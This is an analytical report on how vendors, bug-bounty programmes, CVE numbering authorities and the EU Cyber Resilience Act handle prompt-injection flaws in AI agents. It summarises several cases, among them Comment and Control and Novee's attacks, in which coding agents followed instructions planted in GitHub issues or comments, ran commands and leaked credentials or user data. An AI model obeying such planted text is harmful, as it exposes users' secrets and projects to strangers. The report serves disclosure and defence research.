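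However, the lack of known attacks is weaker evidence than it seems, for the same reasons that EPSS is uninformative here. A successful attack through a hosted agent can look like ordinary work, and the companies able to detect it have no general duty to publish what they find. Failed attempts don't prove much either, because a model that resists one wording may not resist another. A customer may also switch models, as Kiro Web's users could, and lose whatever protection the old one gave.

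Severity doesn't depend on how likely an attack is, so even a complete count of attacks would not show whether a severity score is right. Such a count would help people decide how urgently to look for past attacks and restrict similar agents.

CVSS scores can therefore be criticized for omitting how often an injection succeeds and how many agents it reaches, but not for being too low in general. Omitting the success rate can make a flaw look worse than it is, while omitting the number of agents can make it look milder. AIVSS raises nearly every score without measuring either factor. Vendors could at least measure the success rate on their own platforms by testing each reported attack repeatedly against the models they offer.

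## How vendors, bounty programmes and databases handle reports of agent flaws

In 2026, the security engineer Aonan Guan described how a stranger could hijack coding agents from three vendors, each of which paid a bounty for the report. Guan worked with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University and called the attack Comment and Control. According to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, it worked against Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent. All three are used with GitHub Actions, which runs automated jobs in response to events in a code repository, such as a new issue. The agents followed instructions in titles, issues and comments, and exposed credentials such as API keys.

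Guan blamed the agents' permissions more than their models. Each agent read strangers' text in the same environment that held the project's secrets, and each had tools for running commands. He argued that a code-review agent should have only the tools it needs.

All three vendors confirmed the findings but responded differently. The table combines SecurityWeek's account with The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*.

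| | Anthropic | Google | GitHub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounty | $100 | $1,337 | $500 |
| Classification | Critical, with a score of 9.4 | None reported | Known architectural limitation |
| Change | Blocked one tool and updated the documentation | Added protective instructions to the system prompt | None reported |
| CVE identifier or advisory | None | None | None |

Anthropic called the flaw critical but paid the least for it. The 7 May 2026 version of its bounty policy offers $100 for reports that lead the company to describe a risk in its documentation, and treats most flaws in GitHub Actions as "non-core". If similar terms applied in November 2025, when Anthropic paid Guan, the amount probably reflected the type of product and remedy rather than the flaw's severity.

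The score is also odd. The Next Web reports that Anthropic raised it from 9.3 to 9.4 after confirming that the attack could also steal GitHub tokens. Under CVSS 3.1, that increase would mean switching Scope from Changed to Unchanged, but exposing credentials for another company's service would normally justify the opposite change. Anthropic may have used CVSS 4.0, which can produce both scores.

The missing identifiers matter here because customers had to update the version themselves. Many projects specify which version of each add-on their automated jobs use, so they keep running an old version until somebody changes the setting. As The Next Web points out, without a CVE identifier, a scanner won't flag the old version and a security team has no advisory to track.

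Anthropic could not have assigned an identifier itself in November 2025. It became a CNA on 28 July 2026, with a scope that covers its own software and services, according to Callahan (2026). But GitHub was in a position to assign one. The NVD entry for another Claude Code flaw lists GitHub as the CNA and gives a CVSS 4.0 score of 7.1. Exploiting that flaw required getting untrusted content into the agent's context, and Anthropic had already forced all users onto a fixed version. That flaw has a public record even though current users did not need to act, whereas Comment and Control has none.

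### A second report with different results

In August 2026, the security company Novee presented attacks on Anthropic's Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex that could each begin with one untrusted GitHub issue. Novee found the flaws in the vendors' own repositories, which were running the default configurations (Underhill, 2026, *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents*). The vendors therefore can't easily blame the flaws on how customers configured the tools.

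Anthropic released several patches and assigned CVE-2026-54316. Google rated its flaw 10.0 and changed the trust rules Gemini CLI uses when it runs unattended, even though the change could break existing set-ups. OpenAI separated the stages of its workflow and documented that an agent instruction file could contain untrusted text. Underhill lists an identifier only for Anthropic's flaw.

Anthropic thus treated two similar reports differently within a year. This may be partly because it had become a CNA, but Novee also demonstrated that an attacker could run code on the vendor's systems, and such flaws tend to get identifiers more easily. OpenAI's response is harder to judge. Documenting the risk helps developers who read the documentation, but Novee warned that other organisations with similar multi-stage workflows might still be vulnerable.

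### What the written policies require

Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic each publish rules for reports about their products. The table compares the parts that affect prompt injection.

| | Microsoft | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is prompt injection in scope? | Yes | Yes, in the safety bounty, if the text comes from a third party | Not named; jailbreaks and other content issues are out of scope |
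| What harm must the researcher show? | A specific security impact, such as a leak of another user's data | A harmful action or a leak of the user's sensitive data | A working demonstration of a flaw in infrastructure or code |
| How repeatable must it be? | It must work on the latest version | It must work at least 50 per cent of the time | The steps must be detailed enough to reproduce it |
| When does a CVE identifier follow? | For critical cloud flaws, even if customers need not act | For distributed software, but generally not for server-side flaws | The bounty policy has no rule |

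Under Microsoft's severity table for AI systems, a prompt injection is Critical if it lets an attacker steal another user's data, or perform privileged actions as that user, without any interaction by the victim. If the victim must click something, it is Important. In June 2024, Microsoft also promised to "issue CVEs for critical cloud service vulnerabilities" (quoted in TechBriefly's *Microsoft confirms critical cloud vulnerabilities*, 2025).

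These policies make ShareLeak's identifier less surprising than Capsule suggested when it called the decision "highly unusual". ShareLeak needed no user interaction and leaked customer data, so it was Critical under the table and the promise covered it. EchoLeak also fits these policies, but SearchLeak does not. Its victim had to click a link, which would make it Important under the table, yet Microsoft labelled it Critical. Microsoft describes the table as a guideline and also considers how easy a flaw is to exploit, so it may have decided that one click on a genuine Microsoft link was a small obstacle.

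Microsoft doesn't regard extracting a system prompt as a vulnerability at all. VulnCheck assigned the OpsTree flaw an identifier for just that.

OpenAI (2025) takes nearly the opposite position on hosted services, saying it will "generally not reserve a CVE ID for server-side issues". It also excludes misconfigurations and extra hardening measures. OpenAI (2026) launched a separate bounty programme for safety problems, including hijacked browser and ChatGPT agents, even if the problem doesn't meet the criteria for a security vulnerability. A researcher could therefore earn a bounty for making a hosted agent leak a user's email, even though the flaw might never appear in the CVE catalogue.

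Microsoft and OpenAI are both CNAs under the same rules. Microsoft's *Toward greater transparency* (2024) points to the word "or" in the CVE Program's recommendation, which encourages identifiers for flaws that could cause significant harm or require action by others. Microsoft took this to include serious flaws that customers don't have to fix. OpenAI's exclusion is hard to reconcile with that reading or with the binding rule against deciding solely on the type of technology, although the word "generally" in the exclusion leaves OpenAI room to make exceptions.

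Bounty payments also depend on how a researcher classifies a flaw. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, which covers the consumer versions of Copilot, offers up to $8,000 for inference manipulation, the category that contains prompt injection. It offers up to $12,000 for information disclosure, $20,000 for command injection and $30,000 for code injection. Microsoft pays the highest award for which a report qualifies, so a researcher whose injected text runs a command has good reason to emphasise the command. A researcher who finds a data leak has less to gain, but can still earn up to 50% more by presenting it as information disclosure.

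### Known issues

Google and GitHub have each treated prompt injection as a known issue. In November 2025, Google listed data leaks and code execution through prompt injection in Antigravity, its coding tool, as "known issues" that it was working to fix, according to Willison (2025). This made reports of them ineligible for a reward. GitHub first dismissed Guan's report as a known issue that it could not reproduce, then paid him and said the work had "sparked some great internal discussions".

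Similar exclusions appear elsewhere. Microsoft's Copilot programme might not pay for a category of flaw if the company is already investigating broad mitigations for it. In its May policy, Anthropic warned that it would probably close reports of Claude Code permission-prompt bypasses as duplicates, because it was working on a more complete fix.

Bounty programmes have a sound reason not to pay separately for every wording that exploits the same weakness. Doing so would be expensive, and one fix for the cause is better than many fixes for individual attacks. But CVE records are for warning users about flaws, and users need that warning more when the vendor knows about a flaw and hasn't fixed it. The CVE Program's definition of a vulnerability has no exception for flaws that the vendor already knew about.

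Bounty terms can also delay publication. Microsoft's *Bounty Program Guidelines*, last updated on 20 November 2026, require researchers to keep a report confidential until Microsoft has fixed the flaw, and to withhold detailed exploit code for another 30 days. A researcher who sets a deadline for the fix loses the bounty. Anyone who disagrees with a severity rating or a payment can ask for one re-review within 30 days, after which Microsoft's decision is final.

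These terms discourage researchers from triggering the CVE Program's 72-hour deadlines, which apply only once a flaw is public. A researcher who publishes early to trigger them may have to repay the bounty. Researchers can opt out of Microsoft's bounties. Larger security companies may be willing to do so for the publicity, but someone working alone may find it harder to give up $8,000.

### Attacks that work only some of the time

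GitHub could not at first reproduce the Copilot attack, a common difficulty with prompt-injection reports. A conventional flaw usually works every time under the same conditions, so if a vendor follows the researcher's steps and nothing happens, the report is probably wrong or incomplete. A failed attempt is weaker evidence against a prompt-injection report, because a language model can respond differently to the same text. tianpan.co's *The Prompt-Injection Bug Bounty* (2026) adds that an AI feature often has no exact specification beyond responding helpfully, so even a successful demonstration may not establish that anything is broken.

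If an attack succeeds 30 per cent of the time, a vendor that tries it three times has a 34 per cent chance of seeing it fail every time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). A vendor that closes the report after those three failures has rejected a real attack.

OpenAI's 50 per cent threshold is clearer than a general demand for reproducible steps, but the announcement doesn't specify how many tests to run. The following figures assume that the tests are independent and that OpenAI accepts an attack that works in at least five out of ten.

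| True success rate | Chance of passing the test | Chance of at least one success in 20 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 0.2 per cent | 88 per cent |
| 30 per cent | 15 per cent | 99.9 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 62 per cent | Over 99.9 per cent |
| 70 per cent | 95 per cent | Over 99.9 per cent |

An attack that exactly meets the threshold would fail this test more than a third of the time. The larger problem is that the threshold is based on how often a single attempt succeeds. An attack with a 10 per cent success rate would almost never qualify for a bounty, but it would probably succeed within 20 attempts on a public form like ShareLeak's. The threshold makes more sense when an attacker has only one chance, as when a user visits a hostile page once.

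OpenAI has a practical reason to set a high threshold for reports. tianpan.co cites figures from HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes for many companies, that show a 540 per cent rise in prompt-injection findings in 2025. A vendor that had to investigate every attack that worked once would have less time for attacks that work reliably. It could still vary the threshold depending on whether an attack can be repeated easily.

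Researchers can make such reports easier to assess by giving the number of attempts and successes, the date, the model and the agent's settings. Microsoft asks for the conversation ID in Copilot reports, which presumably lets its staff examine the original exchange even if they can't repeat it. A CVE record has no standard field for a success rate, but a vendor could include one in the description.

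### Models that change without a version number

In its guidelines, Microsoft asks researchers for the exact version of the product they tested, or for a web address if it is an online service. For an agent such as Copilot, the address doesn't identify the model, system prompt or filters in use during the test, any of which Microsoft can change without telling users.

An attack that worked when it was reported may fail in the vendor's test because the vendor has fixed the cause, because a new model resists that particular wording, or because the attack doesn't succeed every time and the vendor tried it only a few times. Microsoft's requirement that an attack work on the latest version doesn't distinguish between these cases. If the vendor closes the report after changing the model, the agent still has the permissions that made the attack dangerous, and another model change could make the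 attack work again.

An agent vendor could use dates in place of version numbers, as Amazon did for Kiro Web, and also record when it changed models or system prompts. Customers would then know which logs to search, and researchers would know whether to repeat an old test.

### Fixes that block one route

Google responded to Comment and Control by adding instructions to the model. Guan told SecurityWeek that this left the agent with the same tools, so the attack scenario hadn't changed. Anthropic blocked one tool that the demonstration had used. Guan said the attack still worked in principle with different text, but he had not attempted a full bypass of the fix.

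A technical countermeasure can be sound but narrow. *GitInject* (2026) examines prompt injections in automated software-development jobs. One of its countermeasures stops a job from saving an access token where the agent can read it. This removes the credential that one attack steals but doesn't prevent other kinds of credential theft. Another lets only a project's members and owners trigger the agent, which blocks the attacker's access to it.

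Anthropic made a more basic change to a different product in July 2026, after a researcher got Claude to leak a user's name, home city and employer by leading its web-fetching tool through a series of links. Willison (2026) reports that Anthropic removed the tool's ability to follow links in the pages it fetched. This blocks that route whatever the model does, but users lose a useful feature. Anthropic paid no bounty, saying it had already found the problem internally.

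CVE records usually describe a flaw as fixed whether the fix depends on the model recognising hostile text or removes the permission the attack used. Vendors could say which kind of fix they have made. If it depends on the model recognising hostile text, customers should expect someone to find another wording that works, and should restrict the agent's permissions in the meantime. If it removes the permission, they can worry less about new wordings.

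### When nobody owns the whole fix

Some remedies depend on customers who may not know that they have the flaw. GitHub publishes templates that developers copy for automated jobs. One template used a model to summarise issues and inserted the summary into a command, so a stranger could write an issue that caused a command of their own to run. GitHub corrected the template, but existing copies don't update automatically. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (2026) found that workflows in 93 projects still used the older version. Scanners couldn't have found them from a CVE record alone, because a copied template has no version number to check.

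Vendors also limit their responsibility for what customers build or choose. Microsoft's Copilot programme excludes flaws in applications that users create. Anthropic says users are responsible if they let Claude Code edit files without asking and other software then runs one of those files. This resembles the CVE Program's exception for well-documented changes to default settings, and is reasonable if the documentation explains the danger plainly.

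A report can also move from the application vendor to the model's maker. Microsoft tells researchers to report flaws in OpenAI's models directly to OpenAI. OpenAI's CVE policy excludes jailbreaks and other model behaviour, and generally excludes server-side flaws. A prompt injection that Microsoft attributed to the model could therefore pass through two CNAs without receiving an identifier. The researcher would do better to describe the permission that made the attack harmful, since that is part of Microsoft's product.

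### The NVD's priorities and AI tools

When a vendor does publish a record, NVD staff are now less likely to check it. Records outside NIST's April priorities (known exploitation, federal use and critical software) now get the status "Lowest Priority, not scheduled", according to *Anthropic All Thumbs in Attack on the Security Industry* (2026), a flyingpenguin blog post that is hostile to Anthropic but specific about NIST's categories.

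Some AI agents are more likely than others to fall into those categories. Microsoft's office products are common in government, which may explain why the NVD analysed SearchLeak in June. A small open-source framework such as PraisonAI is much less likely to qualify unless attackers are known to have exploited it. NIST's list of critical-software categories, drawn up in 2021, includes web browsers and operating systems but has no category for agents.

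The loss is greater for open-source agents than for hosted ones. An analyst who reads an open-source project's code and advisory can check the vendor's answers and the list of affected versions. This review might have caught the omission of version 3.1.2 from the Flowise record. For a hosted product, the analyst often has only one sentence from the vendor, so a second score isn't necessarily better, as in the SearchLeak case.

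The Claude Code entry mentioned above had no NVD assessment even before April, so NIST's change isn't the only reason that AI tools lack a second score. Serious flaws have since grown more numerous. Epoch AI (2026) found that CNAs published more than 3.5 times as many High and Critical CVEs in June 2026 as in the busiest month before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find and exploit software flaws by itself.

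### The July forum

The CVE Program held its forum on 30 July 2026 in response to that growth. More than 700 people from 70 countries registered. Participants mainly discussed using AI to find flaws in ordinary software, but two of the requests would also help with flaws in agents.

Speakers asked for more context about exploitability. According to CVE Program notes from the event, Ray Carney of Tenable said organisations need to know whether attackers can reach a flaw in their own environment and whether anyone is exploiting it. For an agent, that would include who can send it text, what it can read and where it can send information.

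Saeed Abbasi of Qualys, which sells vulnerability scanners, asked for CVE data that shows how attackers combine flaws. Prompt injection is often one part of a chain. SearchLeak's three weaknesses share a single identifier, and its record describes none of them separately. Cursor's record covers a missing approval step that an attacker could exploit only through a separate prompt injection. If records linked the flaws in a chain, an administrator could see that fixing any one of them might block the attack, and a researcher could see which flaw a vendor had left unfixed.

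Erick Galinkin of NVIDIA warned that AI-written reports can exaggerate severity, especially when someone asks a model for a score without making it work through the criteria. He said models do better when they assess each CVSS metric separately. Separate assessments would also make errors easier to find, but they wouldn't settle human scorers' disagreements over Scope.

Daniel Larson of CISA said that CNAs of last resort, which handle flaws outside other CNAs' scopes, may have to make decisions with incomplete technical information and depend on suppliers that are already overloaded. These problems limit the practical effect of the August rule change that lets researchers turn to such a CNA. If a report concerns a hosted agent, the CNA can't run its own copy of the product to check it.

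The participants supported further work on data standards and CVE processes, but they reached no clear consensus on broader changes to the programme.

### AI developers as numbering authorities

In April 2026, CISA's Lindsey Cerkovnik said that AI companies "should be better represented" in the CVE Program, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). Cerkovnik led the branch that manages coordinated disclosure for the programme and has since joined Anthropic as its head of vulnerability disclosure.

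For an initial six months, the CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* lets developers of the most advanced AI models assign CVE identifiers to flaws they discover with AI. They must supply reproducible evidence, have a person validate each finding and describe the affected versions. The CVE Program also encourages them to document the conditions an attack needs and to provide an SSVC analysis.

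The pilot covers flaws these companies find in other organisations' software. One sentence in the document mentions research on "frontier labs' products and applications", which could suggest that the pilot also covers their own agents, but under the operating rules a participant may not use the researcher role to assign an identifier if the product's supplier is itself a CNA. OpenAI and Anthropic are both CNAs for their own products, so each decides about its own agents under its ordinary supplier role.

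The same rule prevents either company from assigning identifiers to flaws in the other's agents. If Anthropic found a prompt injection in Codex, OpenAI would decide whether to assign an identifier, and Salesforce would decide for flaws in Agentforce. The pilot therefore adds no outside check on the largest agent vendors. It could help with small open-source agents whose makers aren't CNAs. After contacting the maker, a participant can assign an identifier if no other CNA has done so within 72 hours.

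Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* makes the same division, covering flaws that Anthropic finds in other people's software and generally leaving outside reports about Anthropic's products to a separate policy.

Maintainers already have a large backlog of reported flaws. According to Anthropic's disclosure dashboard, maintainers of the affected software had received 5,087 findings by 2 November 2026 and patched 629 of them. Those findings had led to 733 CVE or GitHub advisories. A maintainer with hundreds of conventional bugs to repair may not give much time to a prompt injection that works on one attempt in ten.

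### Reporting duties under the EU Cyber Resilience Act

The policies above are largely voluntary, but since 11 September 2026 EU law has required some manufacturers to report attacks. The Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software products sold in the EU. If a manufacturer learns that attackers are actively exploiting a flaw in its product, it must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available. The reports go to a national incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The manufacturer must also inform affected users.

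These duties apply when a flaw has been used in an actual attack, whether or not it has a CVE identifier or a CVSS score, so a vendor can't avoid them by declining to assign an identifier. Researchers demonstrated Comment and Control, ShareLeak and PipeLeak, but nobody has reported malicious use of them, so a manufacturer would have had no exploited flaw to report, however serious the demonstration was. Manufacturers have a separate duty to report severe incidents that affect a product's security.

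The law covers coding agents that developers install, such as Claude Code and Cursor. It also covers remote processing that the product needs to perform one of its functions, if the manufacturer designed that processing or had it designed under its responsibility. An attack on the manufacturer's own servers could therefore count as an attack on the installed agent. This is less clear if the agent relies on another company's model, because the agent's manufacturer didn't design that service.

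A service that customers use only through a web browser generally falls outside the Act. This probably excludes Copilot Studio and Agentforce when customers use them this way, while Copilot features built into installed Office programs are more likely to be covered. The EU's NIS2 Directive separately requires cloud providers to report significant incidents, but it covers disruption and damage to services and their users, not individual product flaws.

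Even where the Act applies, a manufacturer has to report an attack only once it becomes aware of it, so a vendor that doesn't look for misuse of its agents may never have anything to report.
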